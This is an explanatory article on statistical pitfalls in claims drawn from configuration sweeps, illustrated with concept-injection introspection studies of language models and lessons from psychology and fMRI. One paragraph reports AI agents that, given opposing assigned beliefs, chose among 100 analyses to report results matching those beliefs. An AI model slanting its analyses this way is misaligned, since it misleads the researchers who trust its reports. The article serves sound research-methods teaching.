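# Statistical standards for claims that a model has a capacity, when the evidence comes from a search over many configurations

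## What a configuration sweep is, and why its best result can mislead

In a configuration sweep, researchers run an experiment many times, changing the settings each time. In studies of language models, the settings are usually where in the model the researchers intervene, how strongly they intervene, how they word the prompt, and which concept or task they test. Each combination of settings, such as layer 30, strength 4 and prompt A, is called a configuration, or cell. Sweeping is sensible because researchers can't work out beforehand which settings will bring out a capacity, and a single guess would often miss it. But the configuration in which the capacity showed most clearly can mislead, because scores vary partly by chance and the highest of many scores is more likely than the others to have benefited from it. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, and most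 of what they learned applies to language models.

### Layers, activations and steering vectors

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token in a series of stages called layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it has read. The list that passes from one layer to the next is called the residual stream. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes steering as a shift of this stream along a chosen direction while the model's parameters stay fixed. In Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries, so one can think of the model's state at a given layer as a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions.

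A steering vector is a direction in that space which stands for a concept. To find one, researchers commonly run the model on texts that differ in the concept of interest and subtract one set of activations from the other. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the method to work from 2023 that subtracted the activations for contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate"; a refinement from the same year averages the difference over many pairs of examples. The researchers then add the vector back while the model is working on something else:

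h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the injection strength. Later layers process h′ as they would any other state. The value of α means little outside its own study, because the length of v depends on the model and on the method used to construct v. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an average length of 4,664 for Gemma3-27B, with a spread of ±982. Two concepts injected at "strength 4" in that study may therefore change h by rather different amounts.

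### The injected-thoughts experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether a model can report on its own internal state. Conversation alone cannot settle this, because a model trained on human writing can talk fluently about inner states whatever is going on inside it. Lindsey therefore put a known concept into the model's activations, a method called concept injection, and compared the model's report with that concept.

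To make each vector, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 words he selected at random, such as dust, trumpets, secrecy or bread. He recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average of the same measurement over 100 other words. Ideally, the difference represents whatever distinguishes that word from words in general.

The prompt describes a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break just before this question and continues through the model's whole answer. When a thought has been injected, the model can succeed at detection by saying that something is there, and at identification by naming it. When nothing has been injected,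 a "yes" is a false alarm.

Lindsey tried strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 at roughly evenly spaced layers from the beginning of each model to its end. He did this for nine Claude models then or formerly on offer to the public, and for variants of them with different final training. Each combination of model, layer and strength got 50 trials, with the word drawn at random and some randomness in the model's choice of tokens. That makes thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, and so another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded them. An answer counted as a success only if it met four criteria:

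- it answered yes to the question about an injected thought;
- it named the right concept;
- it reported the thought before mentioning the word;
- it was coherent.

The requirement about order excludes cases in which the model could have inferred the answer from its own output. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, then called its mental state typical of its "amphitheaters", and only then said something was odd.

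Using one model to grade another, known as LLM-as-a-judge, is now common. It is cheap and fast, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. The same paper notes that judges tend to favor text they generated themselves, which could matter when a Claude model grades Claude models. Judges also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared two graders whose essay marks tracked human marks equally well, and found that their marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. A yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for such differences than an essay mark does, but Lindsey's grading instructions still leave some because they also accept a "closely related" concept.

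In the headline result, Claude Opus 4.1 met all four criteria on about 20% of trials at strength 2 and the best layer, which is about two thirds of the way through the model. That is about ten answers in a cell of 50 trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials without an injection, and neither did the other publicly available models. Lindsey also checked that the injections do not simply push the model towards "yes". Performance is much worse away from the best cell. The model mostly fails to report weak injections, while strong ones produce what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the model rambles about the concept or emits garbled text. He says that failure remains the norm.

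Other groups have since run larger sweeps of the same kind. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied two open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. On Qwen, they tested all 821 of their concepts at every combination of 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 75 configurations and 61,575 trials. Averaged over strengths, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. Correct identification peaked at layer 70, at 13.9%. The "best" configuration therefore depends on the score used, and choosing a score is itself a small search.

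Researchers also tend to reuse the winning configuration in later experiments. Most experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* use layer 37 and strength 4 because this pair gave the highest rate of introspection on Gemma3-27B. For each of its models, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested eight strengths at every layer in a range, with 1,000 injected trials for each pair, and then adopted the pair that ranked first.

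### Two senses of "emergent"

Lindsey's title and Lederman and Mahowald's title both use the word "emergent", which has several meanings. In what we can call the scale sense, used in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) found at least four uses of the word, including an untrained sense that covers any property a model exhibits without explicit training for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) takes a stricter usage from the study of complex systems and would look for evidence such as new internal models of computation, which a success rate alone cannot supply.

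The untrained sense and the scale sense call for different evidence. Showing that a capacity is emergent in the untrained sense requires a real effect in at least one configuration and grounds for thinking that training did not aim at it. Those grounds are hard to establish because, as *Key Claims* argues, for most models nobody can trace which training texts might have supplied a given behavior. Concept injection is a comparatively favorable case because, as Lindsey points out, the models never encountered it during training, though they certainly encountered plenty of writing about introspection. Showing emergence in the scale sense requires comparing a series of models in a way that is fair to each.

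Lederman and Mahowald use the word in the untrained sense. Lindsey's experiment also mainly supports the untrained sense, but he suggests that introspective abilities may emerge as models improve, since the two most capable models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. That is close to the scale sense, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because performance did not correlate strongly with capability among the other models, and the comparison used the best layer and strength from each model's own sweep.

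### Null hypotheses, p-values and error rates

To judge whether a result could be luck, one has to say what luck would produce. The null hypothesis is the statement that there is no effect: the drug does nothing, or the model's answers carry no information about the injection. The p-value is then, in the informal definition of Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the probability under a specified statistical model of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. (The ASA is the American Statistical Association.)

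Suppose a model has to identify which of ten positions in a text an injection was made at. A model that guesses blindly will be right 10% of the time, or on 5 trials out of 50 on average. If the model is right on 10 trials, the p-value is the chance that a blind guesser would score 10 or more, about 0.025.

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the model was guessing, so it cannot also be the probability that the model was guessing. People often mistake it for that probability. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this error, among others, in every group from students to statistics instructors.

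By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. When no effect exists, a sound test will still give a significant result up to 5% of the time, and each such result is a false finding (a "Type I error"). The 5% is a rate over many repetitions of the procedure, not the chance that any single result is false, and a sweep repeats the procedure many times.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. If a capacity produces a success on 2% of trials, more than a third of cells with 50 trials each will have no successes, so a 50-trial cell with no successes is weak evidence that the capacity is absent.

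When there are many tests, two further error rates matter. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the results that researchers declare positive. A researcher mapping the layers where injection works can tolerate one false cell among 20 positive ones, so the false discovery rate is the natural one to control. A researcher whose whole claim rests on a single cell would want to control the family-wise error rate instead. If no cell has an effect, the two rates are equal, because every positive result is then false.

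### Seventy-five chances to be lucky

Take a sweep with 75 configurations, the size of Lederman and Mahowald's on Qwen, and suppose that the capacity does not exist. Suppose also that the test in each cell has exactly a 5% chance of a false finding, and that the cells are independent of one another, meaning that the result in one cell carries no information about the result in any other. A given cell then stays above p = 0.05 with probability 0.95. All 75 do so with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 75 times, or 0.95^75, which is about 0.02. The chance that at least one cell falls below 0.05 is therefore

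1 − 0.95^75 ≈ 0.98

or 98%. On average there will be between three and four such cells. The chance climbs quickly with the size of the search: it is 23% for 5 configurations, 40% for 10, and past one half at 14. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator to companies that run trials, works the same sum for a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on each measure of a drug's success, and arrives at about 22% for ten independent measures.

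A study that reports success rates without p-values still has this problem. Wasserstein and Lazar note that it arises whenever researchers choose what to present based on the results and do not tell the reader about the choice. It also occurs outside steering research. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) scores the similarity of two models by the maximum over all pairs of their layers, and has to correct for the inflation this causes.

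How much damage the search does depends on how easily chance can produce a success. In the task with ten positions, a blind guesser reaches 20% or better in at least one of 75 independent cells about 84% of the time. A best cell of 20% would be no news there. Lindsey's 20% is a different matter, because his successes are hard to come by through luck. Zero false alarms in 100 control trials make a false-alarm rate much above 3% implausible, and even at 3% a cell of 50 trials would contain ten or more false alarms only about twice in a million. They would have to name the right word besides. Chance in this simple form does not explain his result, whatever the exact number of cells. (Whether a model left untouched is the right thing to compare with is a separate issue, since the injection itself makes the word likelier to appear.)

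The evidence that some effect exists is stronger than the evidence that its rate is 20%. With 50 trials, a cell with a true rate of 20% will typically score five or six percentage points above or below that. If ten cells all had a true rate of 15%, the best of them would score about 23% on average, and a reader who saw only that cell would overestimate the strength of the capacity by about half.

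The 98% figure assumes that configurations are independent, which is false for any real sweep because they overlap a great deal. Strengths 4.0 and 4.5 at one layer use the same vector and differ only in how far they push. Neighboring layers hold similar contents, since each layer makes only a modest change to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the cosine similarity of activations at neighboring layers (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and found it was often close to 1. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found somewhat lower similarity for concept vectors, 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, fading over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts gave the same numbers, so the similarity comes from the residual stream and doesn't depend on the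 vector representing a concept. The overlap also affects behavior. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), a vector taken from layer 13 also steered the model when the researchers applied it at other layers.

Cells also share materials. In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, every cell uses the same 821 concepts, the same prompt and the same grader, Claude 3 Haiku. If the grader accepts one common answer too readily, it does so in all 75 cells.

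Overlap of this kind usually brings the chance of a false finding down from 98%. The FDA guidance makes the same point about correlated measures in a drug trial, where the error rate still rises but potentially by less. If all 75 cells always gave the same result, they would amount to a single test and the chance would be 5%. If they carried as much independent variation as ten separate tests, it would be 40%. To find out where a given sweep falls between 5% and 98%, researchers have to run the same search where the capacity cannot be at work, because the number of cells does not determine it. The overlap also weakens the argument that a peak in a layer plot must be real because the layers on either side of it score well too. Layers 30, 35 and 40 may agree because the effect is there, or because all three were tested with nearly the same vectors, the same words and the same lenient grader.

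## What psychology and brain imaging learned from findings that did not replicate

Psychologists and brain-imaging researchers were searching through many possible results long before anyone searched the layers of a language model, and they have since tested whether their findings replicate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats had positive results, compared with 97% of the originals. *Isolating the sources of pipeline-variability in group-level task-fMRI results* cites these figures and also reports that the first three Many Labs projects, a similar effort, re-evaluated 51 studies and found significant effects in roughly 60%.

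A failed replication does not show that the original finding was false, because the replication may have missed a real effect. But the original studies' 97% success rate is suspiciously high. Even if all 100 effects were real, studies with 80% power would have found only about 80 of them. The most likely explanation is that researchers and journals selected which results to publish.

### Small choices that add up

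*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how such choices work through an experiment with an impossible result. In the paper's first description of the experiment, 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

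The data were genuine, but the description omitted that the researchers had tested 34 students, used a third song, and asked ten other questions. They had also checked for significance after about every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

Simmons and his co-authors then simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant. The rate should have been 5%. Each of the choices they simulated has a rough counterpart in a sweep:

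| Choice left open | False findings at p < 0.05 | Counterpart in a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Scoring detection, identification or a mixture |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Adding trials to a promising cell |
| With or without gender in the analysis | 11.7% | With or without an adjustment for, say, word frequency |
| Three conditions, reporting any two or all three | 12.6% | Trying three prompts and reporting those that work |
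| All four choices together | 60.7% | All of these within a single cell |

The 98% chance of a false finding in a sweep of 75 independent cells assumed that the test in each cell had a 5% false positive rate. A researcher who also makes choices like those in the table raises that rate, which makes a false finding somewhere in the sweep even more likely.

Simmons and colleagues considered correcting the significance threshold for the number of choices researchers made, but rejected the idea because nobody can say which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding. They asked researchers to disclose their choices instead. Their objection applies only partly to a sweep over configurations. Researchers can count the configurations in the sweep and correct for them, but they can't easily count the scoring rules they would have been willing to try.

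Disclosure has had limited success. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) looked at 23 articles that cited their disclosure rules and found that only four cited all the rules. Most often, the articles cited only the rule about a minimum sample size, which Simmons and colleagues consider the least important. They now favor preregistration.

### One analysis, and the others that might have been

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem often affects researchers who have run only one analysis. If a researcher fixes the details of the analysis φ, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare, before seeing the data y, the test is T(y; φ) and its p-value is valid. If the researcher chooses those details after seeing the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)). Different data would then have led to a different analysis, and the p-value doesn't account for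 the chance that this analysis would also have succeeded. This happens even without "fishing", which means running test after test and reporting the best.

Gelman and Loken's best-known example is the psychologist Daryl Bem's claim that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen, but not of other pictures. They point out that success with only the other pictures would also have counted as evidence, since the erotic ones might be distracting. Better scores in the second half of the session would have suggested learning, and worse scores would have suggested fatigue. Bem replied that his hypothesis came from earlier studies. Gelman and Loken accept this but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical hypotheses.

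"The model can introspect" is a hypothesis of this kind. A researcher can explain a late peak in detection by saying that late layers hold the abstract states a model could report on, or an early peak by saying that an early injection leaves more layers that can detect it. In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep on Qwen, detection peaked early and identification peaked late. A researcher who had seen only one of these peaks could easily have explained it. The explanation would have looked like a prediction, even though the researcher would have given a different one if the peak had been elsewhere.

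Gelman and Loken concede that multiplicity matters less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. This helps Lindsey's claim that some effect exists much more than it helps claims about which layer has the strongest effect, because the differences between layers are smaller.

However, an effect that looks large in the first data may not be large. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), a later version of Gelman and Loken's argument, describes how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists tended to see images as black or white rather than as shades of gray. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed protocol. Based on their first estimate of the effect, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59. If luck had inflated that estimate, the 99% figure was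 too high as well.

### The salmon in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels, and researchers commonly run a separate test in each one. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if its test gave p < 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

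By this standard, the salmon had a cluster of active voxels measuring 81 cubic millimeters in its brain cavity and a smaller cluster in its spinal column. When Bennett and colleagues controlled either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of 0.001 would produce an average of about 130 false positives if there were no real activity.

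Every major fMRI software package could already correct for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use these corrections. Bennett and colleagues examined fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that 60% to 75% used them, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers did. Bennett and colleagues suspect that investigators didn't want to risk losing their results.

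The counterpart in a sweep is a map of layers and strengths that colors each cell passing its own test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) produced such a map from a language model with random weights.

Many imaging researchers who did not correct for multiple comparisons relied on a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size, assuming that noise would not push several adjacent voxels past the threshold. But adjacent voxels share noise, partly because the software averages each voxel with its neighbors. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "significant" clusters from pure noise almost every time.

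More formal methods calculate how large a cluster would be if it came from noise alone, which requires assumptions about how noise spreads from voxel to voxel. Eklund and colleagues (2016) found that widely used methods of this kind inflated the rate of false positives, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this result among the field's sources of fragility. Using a formula to correct for the overlap between neighboring layers carries a similar risk. The similarity of two layers' activations is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how often both layers will get the same high score by chance.

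### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Correcting for the number of tests protects against declaring an effect that isn't there. It does not make the size of the winning result accurate. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came to this problem through correlations that seemed too good to be true, such as 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region, in a study of 13 people. Noise in two measures limits how strongly they can correlate:

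observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. At those limits, even a perfect relationship between a personality trait and brain activity would produce a measured correlation of just under 0.75.

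Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been computed, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated behavior with activity in every voxel, kept the voxels where the correlation passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues applied the same procedure to random numbers simulating 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, with a threshold of p < 0.01, and obtained very high correlations. With 10 subjects, only correlations above 0.7 can pass that threshold, so the procedure reports a high correlation whenever it selects any voxels.

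Researchers make the same error in a sweep when they pick the layer and strength with the highest success rate and present that rate as the model's ability. Vul and colleagues remark that few readers interpret a very large t value (a test statistic) as the size of an effect, but nearly all interpret a correlation that way. Readers will interpret a success rate that way too, taking "20%" to be how often the model notices an injection.

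Selection can also create a false difference between groups. In one of the studies Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in a brain region called the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, but the researchers had chosen the location because of its correlation in men. Comparing two language models at the layer where the first does best has the same flaw. In the earlier example of ten cells with a true rate of 15%, the best cell scores about 23% by luck, while a second, identical model would average only about 15% in that cell.

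In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) describe "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyze and then to analyze it. They found at least one instance in 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong.

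In that experiment, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each one was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scans to choose voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then divided the scans into a training half and a test half and tried to predict the condition from the pattern of activity. They predicted both the type of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but they did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis could not show that the task effect was an artifact and that the object effect was real but exaggerated.

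The researchers kept training and test scans apart but still went wrong because of the order of their steps. Someone makes the same mistake by picking layer 37 after looking at results for all 500 concepts, and only then setting aside 100 of them as a test. Held-out concepts must play no part in the choice of configuration.

Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. The two explanations are compatible, since selection causes the inflation and sample size determines how large it is. In the ten-cell example, running 1,000 trials per cell instead of 50 would lower the best score to about 17%. This is a reason to trust the sweeps with 1,000 trials per configuration more than those with 50. But running more trials on the same words won't correct for having chosen, by luck, words that work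 at that layer.

### Many teams, one question

Results can also depend on who does the analysis. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps, and their conclusions varied considerably. A team could reach an unusual answer without making an error or trying more than one analysis.

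Collecting the data adds variation of its own. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?* (2025), several teams repeated a hearing experiment from 2015, and the team with the strongest effect differed significantly from the team with the weakest. Any one of them working alone might have reached the opposite conclusion from another. (The paper itself cautions that a test between the two extremes is not very meaningful, because the researchers picked the extremes after seeing the data.)

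Researchers who study concept injection can differ on many such choices, including how they build the vector, which model they use as a grader, and which answers they tell it to accept. If two groups disagree about whether a model introspects, differences in grading may explain the disagreement more than differences between the models.

### What is different about language models

Some of the remedies are much easier for AI researchers than for psychologists. Nosek and his colleagues had to recruit a large new sample to check their finding. AI researchers who find a good configuration with 50 concepts can test it on another 500 the same day, so they have little excuse for measuring an effect with the data they used to find it. A model with fixed weights also carries nothing over between separate trials, so researchers can give it the same prompt with and without the injection. Psychologists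 can't make that comparison with a student, who will have already heard the question by the second trial.

Researchers can rerun an experiment on a model exactly, as long as the model remains available. An exact rerun helps catch errors in code, but it is not a replication in the sense that mattered to psychologists, because using the same words, prompts and random seed will reproduce a lucky result just as well as a real one. To learn whether the finding is more than luck, researchers have to change whatever they want to generalize over, such as the concepts or the wording of the question.

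The ease of running trials on a model also makes the search larger and harder to see. Seventy-five cells are few compared with 130,000 voxels, but 60 layers, 8 strengths, 10 prompts and 100 concepts already make 480,000 combinations. Readers of a steering paper also can't tell how many prompts the researchers tried before the one they printed, whereas readers of an fMRI paper know roughly how many voxels a brain scan contains.

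The cost of collecting data used to limit how long a researcher could keep trying. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional one, and stops when the result is significant or each group reaches 50. This yields a false finding 22% of the time. Without the limit of 50, the probability of eventually reaching p < 0.05 approaches 100%, and a researcher who can generate trials overnight has hardly any limit. They can also rerun the whole study with a new prompt or set of words until the result is significant, and leave the earlier attempts unreported.

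AI agents have now made the analysis cheap as well. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents the same data but opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The reports tended to match the assigned beliefs, and some of the gap between the two sides remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare. An AI reviewer that saw only a summary of each chosen analysis found no major methodological error in 137 of 160.

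## Stating the claim and counting everything that was searched

A researcher who writes that a model "can introspect" may mean that the capacity appears in at least one configuration, that it appears across many, that it depends on a particular layer, that it has a certain size, or that one model has more of it than another. Each claim needs its own test and depends on a different part of the search.

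### Five claims

Lindsey's claim that models can notice injected concepts "in certain scenarios" is an existence claim, so it is true if even one configuration works. The test is to compare the best score in the sweep with the best score the same search reaches when the model cannot be using the capacity.

A claim that some configuration succeeds can be true even when most configurations fail, so readers can't infer from it how a typical configuration performs. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) studied "silicon samples", which are language model answers that stand in for those of human survey respondents. He built them in 252 ways and checked how well each recovered the correlation between two attitude scales. As a benchmark, he repeatedly split the human respondents in half and checked how well one half predicted the other. At least one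 configuration beat this benchmark in 99.7% of the splits, but on average only 45.4% of configurations did.

A claim of robustness covers many configurations, so the result from the best one cannot support it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes detection as robust across diverse prompts, whereas Lederman and Mahowald call the same kind of experiment "highly prompt-sensitive" in their models. Both may be right, since they tested different models. To judge a claim of robustness, a reader needs to know every prompt the researchers tried and how the worst ones performed.

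To claim that a capacity is located at layer 30, a researcher has to test the difference between that layer and the others, or repeat the search on random resamples of the concepts and count how often layer 30 scores highest. Showing that layer 30 beats chance and layer 35 doesn't is not enough. In the earlier task with ten positions, a layer with 10 correct answers out of 50 has p = 0.025 and a layer with 8 has p = 0.12, but a difference of two answers is no evidence that the layers differ. The researcher must also say which score the claim is based on, because detection and identification peaked at different layers on Qwen.

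A claim about how often a model shows a capacity has to specify what counts as a success and which trials are included. Lindsey's 20% is the share of all injected trials on which the model detected the thought, named it and stayed coherent. Lederman and Mahowald's 53.9% is the share of coherent answers that claimed detection, whether or not the model named the right word, so the two figures cannot be compared. Estimating any such rate fairly requires data that was not used to choose the configuration.

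Comparing two models requires an equal search in both. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, the best detection rate was 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. But they swept layers 20 to 90 in both models, which covers most of Qwen's 94 layers but leaves out more than a quarter of Llama's 126, and the strengths also differed. The gap also depends on which score is used, since the best identification rates were almost the same, at 13.9% and 12.9%.

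### Listing the search

The easiest way to list everything that was searched is to follow one trial from beginning to end and find each point where someone had to make a choice. For each choice, the researcher records every value they ran, the values they reported, and whether they had seen any results when they decided. If a researcher looks at fifteen layers and then chooses one to report, the search covered all fifteen. The table applies this method to Lederman and Mahowald's work on Qwen, and its last column gives examples of what such a list can easily miss.

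| Choice | In the Qwen study | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15, from 20 to 90 in steps of 5 | An earlier, coarser scan |
| Strengths | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 6.0 | Strengths that did nothing |
| Token positions | From just before "Trial 1:" to the end of the answer; in one experiment, the prompt only | Other starting points |
| Building the vector | Activations for the concept minus activations for neutral prompts | Other baselines |
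| Concepts | Lindsey's 50 and 771 more | Words with weak vectors |
| Prompts | One main prompt, plus variants as controls | Wordings from before the main run |
| Grading | Claude 3 Haiku with one main prompt; a word-by-word prompt and exact word matching in later experiments | Earlier drafts of the grading prompt |
| Coherence filter | Rates cover coherent answers only | Other cut-offs |
| Models | Qwen and Llama | Models that showed no effect |
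| Dropped runs | An earlier interpretation, withdrawn with reasons | Pilots that nobody wrote up |

The main sweep searched 15 × 5 = 75 configurations, with one trial per concept in each, for a total of 75 × 821 = 61,575 trials. The size of the search is 75 as long as the researchers average over all 821 concepts, because the concepts are then repeated measurements that make each rate more precise. The concepts become part of the search once somebody picks among them, for example by reporting the twenty words the model detects best.

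Other choices enlarge the search without adding trials. Scoring both detection and identification turns 75 rates into 150. Computing each rate over all answers as well as over coherent ones doubles that to 300. These 300 numbers overlap so heavily that correcting for them as 300 separate tests would be far too strict. Listing these choices is useful mainly because it specifies what a researcher must repeat when running the search on a null model. For example, if the real search picked the better of two scores, the null search must do the same.

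Some of the search may have taken place in another study. Lederman and Mahowald took their layers and strengths for Qwen from an earlier replication by Neev Parikh. Borrowing settings is sensible because it prevents researchers from tuning them to their own results. But if the earlier study chose them because they worked on the same model and many of the same words, its search should be counted too.

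Prompts are the hardest item to count, because researchers revise them casually and rarely keep the drafts. In their opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) define the term as adjusting prompts until the output supports the desired conclusion. They also coin "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. They ask researchers to record how they arrived at the final prompt, including the variations. Their main advice is to avoid language models for most data analysis, which doesn't help researchers who study the model itself. Looking for a wording that brings out a capacity is a legitimate way to support a claim that the capacity exists, provided the researcher keeps and counts the wordings that failed.

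### What a filter does to a rate

Researchers usually set aside the garbled answers that strong injections produce. Lederman and Mahowald's grader sorted answers into five classes: coherent, denying introspection, garbled, off topic, and hallucination. Their detection rates cover only the first two, on the grounds that the others are uninformative about introspection. However, the injection itself causes much of the incoherence, so the filter removes more trials from some cells than from others. Here is an example with invented numbers:

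| Strength | Injected trials | Coherent answers | Claims of detection | Share of coherent answers | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 27% |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12% |

Strength 6 is twice as good when measured by how often the model claims detection while it can still answer properly, but less than half as good when measured by how often an injection leads to a usable report. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the table can name either strength as the best.

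A filter can also raise a rate when the model is no more likely to say yes. Suppose the model answers yes on 20 of 100 injected trials and no on 80, and the injection often makes it ramble about the concept afterwards. The rambling reads like a description of the injected thought after a yes but looks off topic after a no, so the grader keeps 16 of the yes answers and only 24 of the no answers. The detection rate among the remaining trials is 16 out of 40, or 40%, instead of 20%. Trials without an injection have no such rambling to filter out, so they would not reveal the problem.

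Something like the changing denominator shows up in real data. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) gave models 100 pairs of food diaries and asked which of the two days was lower in calories. The second day was the correct answer for about 50% of the pairs. The highest rate at which any model chose the second day was 62.9% of valid answers, which with at most 100 answers can only be 39 out of 62. The other 38 answers were dropped because they were still invalid after one retry. Depending on what those answers would have been, the rate for all 100 pairs could be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

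Lederman and Mahowald applied a second filter to whole strengths, keeping one only if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. All five Qwen strengths passed. For Llama they swept 8 layers and 9 strengths, but only four strengths passed, so their count for Llama is 8 × 4 × 821 = 26,272 trials. The full grid would have 59,112.

The 25% threshold selects strengths by the same outcome that the study then reports. If nine strengths had best-layer detection rates of 4, 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 34, 30 and 12%, their average would be 20%. The four that pass the threshold would average 30.5%, and no set of passing strengths could average less than 25%. Lederman and Mahowald state their rule and show the weaker strengths in an appendix, so readers can see what was removed. The rule also matters little to their main argument, that models detect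 injections more readily than they identify them. Choosing strengths for high detection biases the Llama results toward that conclusion, but the gap between detection and identification is larger on Qwen, where the filter removed nothing.

Researchers can limit this problem in several ways. Lindsey made coherence one of the criteria for success, so a garbled answer counts as a failure and stays in the denominator. Cummins likewise counts refusals and malformed output as part of a configuration's performance. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at a fixed level of coherence, adjusting each method's strength to reach it. The simplest remedy is to report both rates and the number of answers each is based on.

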